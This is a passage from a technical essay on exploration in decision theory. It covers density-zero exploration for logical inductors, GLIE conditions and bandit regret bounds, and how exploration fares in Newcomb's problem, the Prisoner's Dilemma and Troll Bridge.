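The agent never goes left in these rounds. The first trader's contracts are void every time, so it loses nothing. The second trader's shares are worthless, but if it buys one share on each power of 2, it pays a little over 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which adds up to not much more than a dollar. The third trader's losses are limited in the same way. With a fixed ε, however, the second trader would eventually run out of money.

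A reader asked Garrabrant how fast ε could shrink. He answered that, surprisingly, no formula works if ε tends to zero and is quick to compute. A trader that can compute ε can pick out the first round in which it is below 1/2, then the next round in which it is below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The values of ε in these rounds add up to less than 1, whatever the formula.

### Counting each set of rounds separately

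Garrabrant's repair, density-zero exploration, strengthens the first demand. The expected number of explorations must be infinite on every infinite set of rounds that a trader could pick out, as well as overall. Traders have to be efficiently computable, so only efficiently computable sets matter. The schedule goes as follows:

1. List the programs that provably run in polynomial time, and treat each as picking out a set of rounds.
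2. Give every program a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Call the total weight of the programs that pick out a set X its weight p(X).
3. Number the members of each set X in order, as 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. On the kth member of X, explore with probability at least p(X)/k.

The first step needs the word "provably" because no program can decide, for every other program, whether it runs in polynomial time, but a program can search for proofs that others do. Requiring a proof doesn't exclude any set that a trader could use, because we can fit any efficient program with a clock that stops it at a stated polynomial limit, and then the proof is easy.

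Adding up what all the sets require gives the rate for round n:

εₙ = Σ p(X) · Xₙ, summed over all sets X,

where Xₙ is 1/k if round n is the kth member of X, and 0 if round n is not in X.

A toy version with only three sets shows how the agent explores far more in the rounds that a trader could otherwise have exploited. The set of all rounds has weight 1/2, the even rounds have weight 1/4, and the powers of 2 from 2 upwards have weight 1/4. Round 1,023 belongs only to the first set, so the agent explores with probability 0.5/1,023, or about 0.05%. Round 1,024 belongs to all three. It is the 1,024th round, the 512th even round and the 10th power of 2, so the probability is 0.5/1,024 + 0.25/512 + 0.25/10, or about 2.6%, nearly all of it from the last term.

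The full schedule meets the first demand because the rates on any infinite set X add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). That total is infinite however small p(X) is.

The second demand takes more care, because the rate is a sum over infinitely many sets. Suppose we want the rate to stay below 1%. We choose finitely many sets that together have at least 99.5% of the weight. The other sets together contribute at most 0.5% in any round, since Xₙ is never above 1. The contribution of each chosen set shrinks towards zero, because its members have higher and higher numbers (and a finite set eventually has no members left). After some round, the chosen sets together contribute less than 0.5%, so the rate stays below 1%. The same argument works for any other target, so the rate tends to zero.

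This is consistent with Garrabrant's remark, which applies only to rates that are quick to compute. The combined rate is computable but not quickly, because finding it means running programs whose time limits are larger and larger polynomials, and no single polynomial covers them all. If it were quick to compute, a trader could pick out a sparse set on which the rates had a finite sum, but the construction leaves no such set. The agent can still compute the rate to any accuracy by ignoring sets of tiny weight, and the traders' time limit doesn't apply to the agent or the market.

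The argument also has to cover traders that choose their rounds by watching prices. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such a choice by giving each round a weight between 0 and 1, where the weights vary continuously with market prices and add up to infinity. For example, a trader might give a round weight 0 if the price of some sentence is 50 cents or less, weight 1 if it is above 51 cents, and a weight in between otherwise. These "fuzzy" sets outnumber the fixed ones, so a complete version of the schedule would need to explore infinitely often on them too.

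### How long the guarantee takes

The table compares the schedules. The last column counts the powers of 2 from 2 upwards.

| Rate in round n | Expected explorations in the first million rounds | In all rounds | In all rounds that are powers of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 2⁻ⁿ | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1/n | 14 | Infinite | 1 |
| Density-zero | Depends on the weights | Infinite | Infinite |

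The infinite totals in the last row can build up extremely slowly. For a set with weight 0.01, the set's term in the formula gives only 0.14 expected explorations after a million of its own members. For the term to reach one, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … must reach 100, which takes about 10⁴³ members. If the set is the powers of 2, that happens at around round 2 to the power 10⁴³. With a weight of one in a million, the required number of members has more than 434,000 digits. Other sets that share members with this one may produce explorations sooner, but the proof can't rely on this.

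The weights are also arbitrary. Any computable choice that includes every set gives the same guarantee, yet two agents with different weights could behave differently for longer than any real agent will exist. A designer who knew which rounds were important could give them more weight, but the theory provides no way to find them.

Rates slower than 1/k also work. For example, the agent could explore with probability p(X)/(k ln k) from the second member onwards. Without the weight p(X), those rates add up to only about 3.4 over the first million members, but their total is still infinite. For any series with an infinite total, there is another that grows more slowly and also has an infinite total. Requiring that traders eventually go broke therefore sets no minimum on how often the agent explores in any given number of rounds.

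### When results arrive late

The rate in this schedule is a threshold on a price, so we still need to show that the agent explores infinitely often. The natural proof is by contradiction. If the agent explored only finitely often, a trader could sell shares in "the agent explores" on each member of the set, at a price close to the rate. After the last exploration, none of these shares would pay out, and the proceeds would add up to infinity, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

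The forum post *a difficulty with density zero exploration* pointed out that the proof can fail if the trader learns only after a long delay whether the agent explored. Suppose the rate on the kth member is 1/k, and the result arrives only at member 2k. A trader that sells one share every time has collected about $7.50 by the 1,000th member, but it also has about 500 unsettled shares and can't yet rule out losing a dollar on each. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market. If it waits for each sale to settle before making the next, it sells on members 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or $2 in all.

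In most proofs about logical inductors, a delay like this is harmless because each mispricing earns the trader at least some fixed amount. The trader can wait between trades and still make unlimited money. Here the profit per sale shrinks as the rate falls, so there may be little left to earn by the time the trader can sell again.

An update to the post withdrew most of the worry by adding an assumption. The set must contain a sequence of rounds, f(1), f(2), f(3), ..., in which the result of each round is known before the next. Garrabrant and colleagues call this condition good feedback. They require f(n) to be greater than n and computable in time polynomial in f(n). Because the time limit grows with f(n), f can grow extremely fast, so the rounds can be far enough apart for slow results to arrive.

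The separate counting fixes the proof, because the widely spaced rounds form their own set, B, with its own weight. In the example, B consists of members 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent explores on the kth member of B with probability at least p(B)/k, rather than 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so a trader that waits for every sale to settle can still collect an unlimited sum. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often on B, and hence on any set that contains B. The drawback of the assumption is more delay, because slow results make B sparser.

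### Counting visits in reinforcement learning

The two demands have a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) study an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Its action in each state affects its reward and the state it enters next. The agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state.

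They define a class of exploration rules that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. The agent must take every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its probability of taking the action that looks best must tend to 1. They prove that a standard algorithm, SARSA, then learns the true values and converges to optimal behaviour. The proof has some technical conditions and assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that SARSA needs infinitely many visits because it updates its estimate for an action in a state only when it takes that action there. The market likewise gets feedback about an action only when the agent takes it, because contracts on the other actions are void.

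One rule that qualifies is to explore with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1. The agent has to count visits to each state separately. If n were the time instead, a state that came up only at times 2, 4, 8 and so on would receive only a finite amount of exploration, as in the counterexample above. Separate counts work for a finite number of states that don't overlap, but the rounds in the logical case belong to infinitely many overlapping sets, so density-zero exploration has to divide exploration among the sets by weight.

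Singh and colleagues use an extended form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma to show that if the probabilities of taking an action sum to infinity, the action happens infinitely often. The ordinary form requires the random choices to be independent, but here each choice changes what the agent learns and so affects later probabilities. A logical inductor makes no random choices, so neither form applies, and the proof for it has to use a trader instead.

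They also study agents that explore at a constant rate. These can adapt to changes for longer, but they converge only to the best behaviour available to an agent that must keep exploring, which can differ from the best behaviour overall. In one example with three states, an agent that never explores should go right, which has a value of 75.8, against 74.9 for going left. An agent that explores half the time should go left, for 58.8 against 58.6, because going right leads to a state where exploration may pick a bad action. Their proof for constant exploration also requires the agent to learn less and less from each new result. They call this "somewhat self-contradictory", because in the limit the agent still explores but can no longer learn from what it finds.

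Infinite exploration is necessary here to guarantee that the estimates converge in every environment. Singh and colleagues note that purely greedy learners had some impressive successes without it, including the best backgammon program of the time and systems for controlling elevators.

### How many trials a bandit needs

Neither density-zero exploration nor GLIE requires any particular number of trials by a given round. Lai and Robbins (1985) derived a minimum number for bandit problems in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. They measure a rule by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not always pulling the best lever. They prove that if a rule's regret after n rounds grows more slowly than any positive power of n, even n^0.01, in every bandit of a given class, then the rule must try each worse lever at least about (ln n)/I times. Here I measures how much the gambler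 learns, on average, from one pull about whether that lever is really the best.

For levers that either pay or don't, with success rates θ for the worse one and λ for the better one, the formula is

I = θ ln(θ/λ) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − λ)).

With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, I is about 0.0204, so the gambler needs about 49 ln n trials of the worse lever. That is about 680 trials in a million rounds, which lose the gambler about 68 successes, and only about 1,015 trials in a billion rounds. The theorem describes the limit as n grows, so these figures are rough guides, not strict minimums.

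The proof compares the real bandit with an imaginary one in which the 0.5 lever succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time and is the best. A good rule must mostly avoid this lever in the real bandit and mostly pull it in the imaginary one, but it can distinguish the two bandits only by the results of pulling that lever. After m pulls, the results are typically about e^(0.0204m) times as likely in the real bandit as in the imaginary one. A rule that stops pulling the lever after m pulls would therefore do the same in the imaginary bandit with a probability of about e^(−0.0204m), and would then lose reward in nearly every round. To keep the expected loss small over n rounds, the rule must reduce this probability to about 1/n, which takes m = (ln n)/0.0204 pulls.

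The gambler needs more trials when the levers' success rates are closer. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025), on gamblers who must always stay within a budget, gives a simpler formula for I when the worse lever succeeds half the time. If the gap between the success rates is Δ, then I = −½ ln(1 − 4Δ²), or about 2Δ² when the gap is small. At 0.5 against 0.55, the gambler needs about 2,750 trials in a million rounds, four times as many as before. Each trial loses half as much on average, so the total loss only doubles.

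A gambler who stops exploring early risks a much larger loss. If he tries the 0.5 and 0.6 levers 100 times each and then sticks with whichever did better, he has about an 8% chance of settling on the worse one. Over a million rounds, that means an expected loss of nearly 8,000 successes. *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that for every rule that doesn't randomise, there is some bandit in which the expected number of clearly poor choices, over all time, is infinite. When the rule's regret grows slowly enough, this follows from Lai and Robbins' bound.

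A simpler schedule is enough for a weaker guarantee. Lai and Robbins describe an earlier rule by Robbins for two levers, which fixes in advance two sparse lists of rounds, such as the square numbers and the numbers one above them. The gambler pulls the first lever in every round on one list, the second in every round on the other, and whichever has the better average in all remaining rounds. The share of forced rounds tends to zero, and the average reward tends to that of the better lever. But with the example lists, the number of forced trials in n rounds grows as √n, so the rule fails the stricter condition. In a trillion rounds it would force a million trials of the worse lever, when about 1,350 would be enough.

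Lai and Robbins call a rule "consistent" if its average reward tends to that of the best lever. More recent work, including *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), uses the word for the stricter condition on regret.

Robbins's fixed lists would not work with a logical inductor, because the wealthy trader could use them too. It would bet against the good action only in unlisted rounds, and never lose. The lists work in a bandit because each lever has the same success rate in every round, so a trial in a listed round is evidence about every other round.

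*Musings on Exploration*, a forum post, notes a likeness between density-zero exploration and an optimal learning policy that takes historically rare actions at a roughly logarithmic rate. The likeness is loose. A gambler who explores at rate 1/n makes about 14 forced trials in a million rounds, far fewer than the 680 he needs to tell 0.5 from 0.6 with the required reliability. He would eventually learn which lever is better, but could lose much more than under the optimal policy before then. The logarithm in Lai and Robbins' bound comes from the evidence needed to rule out an alternative, whereas in density-zero exploration it comes from the choice of 1/k, and slower rates would also work.

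### When exploration can stop

These results all require one rule to succeed across a whole class of situations. A gambler who always pulls the first lever has no regret if the first lever is best, but he fails Lai and Robbins' condition because he would do badly on other bandits in the class. An agent whose market happened to price the 10 correctly from the start would gain nothing by exploring. It must explore infinitely often only if the guarantee has to hold for every logical inductor, including those in which a wealthy trader is wrong about some recognisable set of rounds.

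The amount of exploration the guarantee needs therefore depends on what the class includes. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) gives the general form of the bound, which replaces I with its smallest value over all the reward patterns that the class allows and that would make a lever better than the best one. Suppose the gambler knows that the second lever can't succeed more than 55% of the time, and the first in fact succeeds 60% of the time. The class then contains no bandit in which the second lever beats 60%, so the required multiple of ln n is zero and the bound doesn't require the gambler to keep trying the second lever. If instead a lever could have a rare jackpot of unlimited size, the smallest value is zero, and even a logarithmic number of trials is too few.

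In the 5-and-10 problem, a gambler who knew that each option always paid the same amount could stop exploring after trying both once. The agent must keep exploring because the logical induction criterion doesn't link the payoff in one round to the payoff in the next. A trader can therefore bet that the 10 will pay nothing in round 1,024, even if it paid well in every earlier round.

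## What can random exploration not reveal?

Random exploration shows an agent only what happens when it takes an action that nobody expected, no matter how often it explores. This makes no difference in the 5-and-10 problem, because taking the 10 gives the same payoff whether or not anyone predicted it. It matters a great deal when other people or programs predict the agent's action and respond to the prediction.

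*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. A trial like this might well show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But if cars of this type become common and always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, so they cut in front of them and don't give way. Journeys then take much longer than they did in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial couldn't reveal these effects of being known to drive carefully, because it only tested the effect of driving carefully on a given day.

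### A predictor that knows no more than the agent

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a choice whose payoff depends on a prediction of that choice. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. But if the predictor expected the agent to take both, the opaque box is empty.

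Garrabrant adapts this to logical inductors by using the agent's own market as the predictor, so that the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. The agent gets a reward for taking the 10, and a much bigger one for being predicted to take the 5. For illustration, let the payoff be the amount taken plus 10q, where q is the market's probability that the agent takes the 5. (Dividing every payoff by 20 would bring them back into the range from 0 to 1.) An agent that always took the 5, and was known to, would receive 15 per round, against 10 for an agent that always took the 10. With exploration at 1%, the payoffs are as follows:

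| What the agent usually takes | q | Payoff for taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 0.99 | 14.9 | 19.9 | 14.95 |
| The 10 | 0.01 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 10.05 |

Suppose the agent usually takes the 5 at first. Whenever it explores and takes the 10, it receives 19.9 instead of 14.9, so it learns to take the 10. As it does so more often, q falls, and both payoffs fall together. Taking the 10 still pays 5 more than taking the 5 in every round, so the agent never finds a reason to go back, and it ends up with about 10 per round instead of 15.

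The market's estimates are accurate here, so no trader can profit by correcting them. In each round, taking the 10 pays 5 more than the other action, because the market has set q without knowing whether the agent will explore. The agent's habit of taking the 10 loses it money, but that loss never appears as a difference between the two actions within a round. Exploring more often, or on a cleverer schedule, would only confirm that taking the 10 pays 5 more.

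The result changes if the predictor can foresee the exploratory rounds. Garrabrant notes that a much more powerful predictor would reward exploring into the 5 and punish exploring into the 10. With the payoffs above, exploring into the 5 would bring 15 and exploring into the 10 would bring 10, so the agent would learn to take the 5. One of the hopes for asymptotic decision theory, a later proposal, was to handle predictors that are weaker than the agent. Bell and colleagues make a similar distinction. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor doesn't foresee. Ordinary reinforcement learning can model this. They consider the version where the predictor can't foresee the outcome of the agent's randomising more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudorandomly even when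 others know the probabilities from their source code.

### Exploring forever rules out the better policy

Bell and colleagues prove a general result about reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box, and the other box always contains 5. For any fixed policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more on average than taking only the opaque box, yet the best policy is to always take only the opaque box.

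A policy is strongly ratifiable if, when the agent follows it, no action would do better than the ones it takes. Suppose a learner's estimates become accurate for every action, and it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable, because the learner would eventually discover any better action and switch to it. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

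Such learners normally get accurate estimates for every action by exploring infinitely often. For learners that don't, Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions they keep taking must be equally good. A policy of always taking one box meets this condition trivially, because it involves only one action. The exploration schedules that guarantee learning in the 5-and-10 problem therefore rule out the best policy in Newcomb's problem, while an agent that stopped exploring could in principle settle on it. But that agent could also settle on taking the 5 forever in the 5-and-10 problem, so stopping exploration doesn't solve the problem in general.

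The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma when an agent plays against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent starts out cooperating in 99% of rounds. The imitator can predict the agent's habits but not its exploration, so it cooperates with the same probability. The agent then averages 1.98 when it cooperates and 2.98 when it defects. It learns to defect, the imitator learns to expect this, and they end up with about 1 each. The agent sees its opponent become less cooperative, but treats this as unrelated to its own action.

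Bell and colleagues' result also covers an opponent that follows the agent's own policy. In a game that treats both players alike, a policy is then ratifiable exactly when neither player would gain by being the only one to change policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection meets this condition.

FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, does better against a copy of itself. Suppose there is a proof that both copies cooperate. Each copy would find the proof and cooperate. So if the statement "both cooperate" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable without that assumption. Levine notes that this also works for copies that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. Each copy's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. Exploration removes this kind of dependence by design, because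 it works only if traders can't predict it, and an opponent that can't predict exploration can't respond to it.

### Troll Bridge

In Newcomb's problem, exploration gives accurate but unhelpful information. In the Troll Bridge problem, the environment also interferes with the exploration. An agent can stay on its side of a river for a payoff of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 1. If the agent crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0.

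Suppose an agent explores in 1% of rounds, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross, and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimated payoff. If it starts with a low estimate for crossing, it crosses only when exploring. The bridge blows up every time, so the estimate falls to 0 and the agent averages about 0.50 per round. If it starts with a high estimate, it usually crosses by choice. Only about one in 200 of its crossings is exploratory, so the estimate settles at about 0.995 and the agent averages about 0.99 per round. Both estimates correctly describe the crossings the agent makes. The pessimistic agent errs by treating its exploratory crossings as evidence about what would happen if it crossed by choice.

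A harder version defeats even an agent that starts out optimistic. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski sets it out and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent now reasons about its own program in Peano arithmetic, and its estimates respect whatever it has proved. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. With the payoffs used here, the argument goes like this:

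1. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing pays 0.
2. It knows that staying pays 0.5, so as long as its logic is consistent, it won't choose to cross.
3. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring or its logic must be inconsistent. Either way, the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing pays 0, then crossing does pay 0.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing pays 0, and it stays on its side.

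Demski claims that a logical inductor with ε-exploration eventually finds this argument too, though he omits the full proof. The agent might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then one day find the proof and stop. It would refuse to cross even if the penalty for an explosion were only a millionth of a unit, because it has become certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

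This is a problem for anyone who relies on the chicken rule or ε-exploration, which Demski treats as versions of the same idea, to protect an agent from spurious proofs. Such a rule can stop the agent from wrongly proving that the 10 is worthless, but an agent that follows it may prove that a safe bridge will explode.

### Does the proof apply to logical inductors?

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) sketched the argument for agents that use a logical inductor. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if a statement's price jumps to 100% as soon as it is proved, the trader would lose its money once crossing was proved bad, though he agreed that someone should check this.

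The forum post *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) argues that step 2 works because of a loophole in the standard construction of a logical inductor. The construction limits each trader's bets by what the trader could lose, but a bet on a sentence that has already been proved can't lose. When a proof that crossing yields 0 appears, even a small trader can buy an enormous number of shares in that conclusion and outweigh any trader who favours crossing. The post adds that the same loophole undermines the argument that the wealthy trader can keep an agent taking the 5, since a small trader who finds a proof of what the 10 is really worth could outweigh the wealthy one.

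The post's remedy is to limit the size of each trade by the trader's wealth. A rich "enforcer" then buys shares whenever the estimated value of crossing falls below 0.51, which keeps it above the value of staying, 0.5. Other traders can push the estimate down only by selling the enforcer shares for at most 51 cents each, and each share pays a dollar whenever the agent crosses by choice. These traders lose money on average, so a sufficiently rich enforcer should keep control of the estimate. A proof that crossing yields 0 would no longer be enough to stop the agent from crossing, so Step 2 fails and the agent never finds such a proof.

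This result assumes that the order in which proofs appear doesn't favour news of explosions, and that a gambler in a losing game will very rarely catch up with a much richer opponent. The post describes the second assumption as extremely likely but doesn't prove it. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders could exploit it. The post claims that it still keeps every good property proved in the original paper, but calls the solution "horribly hacky" and predicts that the true one won't need exploration steps.

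Demski later objected that such solutions work only because the agent's beliefs follow its proofs closely but not exactly. A more exact match would normally improve the agent's beliefs, but here it would make its decisions much worse. He saw no principled reason to make an exception for this case.

### Is the troll unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* rejects Troll Bridge as an argument against forced exploration, though it opposes forced exploration on other grounds. Randomised trials are one of the main ways to find out what causes what, and the troll specifically punishes the agent for running them. We shouldn't expect an agent to do well in an environment that removes something it needs in order to learn.

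The post supports this by describing trolls for other ways of exploring. Some bandit algorithms deliberately overestimate actions they have rarely tried and also take such actions from time to time. An agent using one of these algorithms could still get stuck avoiding the bridge if its initial estimate for crossing was low enough and the troll punished crossings made under the rare-action rule. Other algorithms add a bonus to each action for the information it would provide, so a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing was above some threshold. Even a person who didn't know how the bridge worked might give up on crossing if the troll punished anyone who considered doing something unusual to see what happened.

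Thompson sampling was the only method the post's author could find that has no exploration step for a troll to target. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that the method still randomises and so is still vulnerable. The author replied that Troll Bridge relies on there being two distinct reasons for crossing, a belief that crossing is best and an exploration rule, whereas Thompson sampling has only one procedure for choosing, but conceded that a different troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

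Suppose the agent gives a 30% probability to "crossing yields 1" and 70% to "crossing yields 0". It draws the favourable hypothesis, and crosses, in 30% of rounds. The original troll has no exploration rule to detect, so the agent crosses safely and soon learns that the bridge is good. But the average value of crossing under its beliefs is 0.3, below the 0.5 for staying, so the modified troll blows up the bridge and the agent learns that crossing is bad. If the two probabilities were reversed, crossing would have the higher average value and the agent would cross safely. Thompson sampling therefore avoids the original problem, but its success against the modified troll depends on its initial beliefs, as it does for other learners.

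Demski largely agrees that a troll who punishes exploration is unfair to a learner that doesn't reason about proofs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) sets two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must fail whatever its initial beliefs are, yet it must seem that the agent could simply cross safely. The version with Löb's theorem passes both tests. The ordinary learner's version fails the first, because a sufficiently optimistic learner gets across. The troll could also punish anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings, but then no agent could build up such a record, and a better agent would have nothing to do differently.

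One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane even there, because an agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind can't do, so its logic would be inconsistent and the bridge would explode. Demski replied by analogy that a chess player considering an odd-looking move shouldn't reason, "if I played that I would have to be insane, so the rest of my moves would be terrible." She might then avoid a good move because it looked insane, even though it looked insane only because she always avoided it.

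The charge of unfairness is convincing against the simple troll, but it doesn't excuse the failures in Newcomb's problem or against an imitator, because nobody in those cases punishes experiments. The drivers around the careful car don't know about the experiment, which is why the trial misleads its designers.

### Exploring where others can see it

If unpredictable exploration reveals only what happens when an action comes as a surprise, perhaps the agent should explore predictably. *Predictable Exploration* (2017), another forum post, considers using a pseudorandom source that others can easily predict. In the Newcomb-like case, the agent would then correctly learn that taking the 5 pays more. The predictor would know in advance which rounds were set aside for each action, so the rounds for the 5 would pay 15 and the rounds for the 10 would pay 10.

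The post describes two defects in this idea. If the agent's own market can predict the exploration, it can also predict which action the agent won't take, and its estimate for that action may again be meaningless. The other defect appears in games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who can predict that the agent will cooperate can defect. Predictable cooperation would then yield 0 and predictable defection 1, so the agent would still learn to defect. For similar reasons, trying predictable actions can't teach an agent when to be unpredictable, as it should be in rock-paper-scissors.

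To deal with games, the post suggests exploring over policies instead of actions. A policy here is a rule for responding to what the agent believes about the other player. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Suppose NicerBot adds one percentage point and the payoffs are those used above. An opponent known always to defect averages 1.02, because NicerBot cooperates 1% of the time. An opponent known to cooperate half the time averages 1.52, and one known to cooperate 99% of the time averages 2.01. An opponent who could see that the agent was trying NicerBot would therefore have a good reason to cooperate, and the agent would learn that NicerBot does well.

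But the opponent has to understand this. The standard agent would defect against NicerBot, for the same reason that it learns to defect against an imitator. A very sophisticated opponent might also defect, because it could withhold cooperation until the agent tried an even more generous policy, training the agent to accept being exploited. Demski points out that two NicerBots facing each other aren't quite stable, because each would gain by cooperating slightly less than the other. With the payoffs above, the opponent does best by cooperating 99% of the time, and cooperating all the time would bring it only 2.

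### Letting an earlier market choose

The remaining defect is that a market that can predict the exploration can't be relied on to price the actions not taken. *Predictable Exploration* avoids this by using two stages of the same market. The agent chooses a policy using an early stage, which has run for far less time, and sometimes explores by picking a policy at random. The early market can't predict these choices, so its estimates for every policy get corrected, but anyone who has run a market for longer, including the other players, can predict them. The agent then runs its own market for the full time and follows the chosen policy in acting on the later prices.

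Demski worked this out in more detail in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. On round n, the agent chooses its policy using the market's state on an earlier day f(n), where f(n) could be log n. The agent learns to take the 10 in the 5-and-10 problem. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take one box if f(n) is small enough for the predictor to work out which policy the agent will choose using that earlier state. It does so even if it has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it acts, because by then it has already committed to a policy.

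Demski nonetheless calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. If f is the natural logarithm, a market that had run for only about 14 days would choose the policy for the millionth round, with no guarantee that its estimates would be good by then. If f grows faster, the market runs for longer before choosing and its estimates improve, but they may already reflect information that the agent would do better to ignore when it chooses a policy, such as the predictor's prediction.

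Richard Ngo later suggested using an even earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra levels don't remove the trade-off between choosing a market so early that it has learned too little and one so late that it has learned too much. In general, nobody can find the right point without already knowing which information to ignore.

Demski also believes that policy selection fails in Troll Bridge. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores over policies. As long as f keeps growing, the early market's prices eventually reflect the argument from Löb's theorem, and the agent selects policies of not crossing, though this takes longer if f grows more slowly.

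A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described exploration as cutting logical links. By acting unpredictably, the agent breaks every link between its choice and other people's reasoning about it, and treats whatever still varies with its action as an effect of that action. Breaking these links is useful when an opponent is trying to guess the agent's move, but the agent should keep those that let a partner predict that it will cooperate. The commenter wanted an agent that predictably chose which links to keep, but saw that this still left the question of how it could estimate the value of links it didn't form.

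### Conditionals and counterfactuals

Exploration makes the agent's conditional expectations accurate. The agent then uses them as counterfactual expectations, which concern what would happen if it took an action, even if it won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats conditional probabilities and causal models as separate approaches to analysing counterfactuals.

Troll Bridge shows the difference. If an agent never chooses to cross, it crosses only when exploring, so a conditional expectation of 0 for crossing is correct. But to decide whether to cross, the agent needs to know what it would get if it crossed by choice, which is 1.

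Estimates for rare actions tend to be poor even as conditional estimates. *Musings on Exploration* points to a theorem about the best estimates available in polynomial time. Under this theorem, conditioning on an event magnifies errors more as the event becomes less likely. If an action has a probability of 1% and the market's price for "the agent takes the action and wins" is off by a tenth of a cent, the conditional estimate is off by 10 cents. At a probability of 0.1%, the same error puts the estimate off by a dollar, the full range of the payoff. Exploring more rarely therefore makes the estimates more sensitive to small errors in price.

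For a deterministic agent, a counterfactual in which it acts differently describes something logically impossible. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs an account of such "counterpossibles". They discuss one approach based on graphical models and another based on proof search.

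Demski proposes that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, but that the agent shouldn't compute one from the other. If they differed, he argues, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit from the agent. Keeping the calculations separate blocks the argument in Troll Bridge. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing would stay at 1 even if it proved that crossing pays 0. The agent would then still cross, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, so the agent never finds the proof, and its conditional expectation for crossing also stays high. The two expectations differ only in a hypothetical case that never arises. A troll could punish any agent that allowed even this hypothetical difference, but no agent could succeed against that troll, because agents without the difference don't cross anyway.

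However, an agent with such free counterfactuals may not learn. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the transparent box, and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Suppose the agent believes that its choice can't affect what is in the boxes. When it takes one box and receives $10, it concludes that it would have received $11 by taking both. A trader that bets taking both would have paid only $1 is right, but the market settles bets on counterfactuals according to the prevailing belief instead of cancelling them, so this trader probably loses its money for good.

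Ordinary conditional contracts avoid that loss, because the trader gets a refund on the action not taken and wins its bets on the action taken. But their prices respond to proofs, which brings back the problem with the bridge. Demski wanted a new kind of contract that still gives refunds but doesn't automatically lose its value when someone proves that an action leads to a bad result. He hadn't constructed one, and expected it would probably still need the chicken rule.

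Another approach is to evaluate whole policies, so that the agent takes into account how others respond to them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be inaccurate. The agent keeps a set of possible models without assigning probabilities to all of them, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent carries their value forward as a constant, so that its later choices remain consistent with its original plan.

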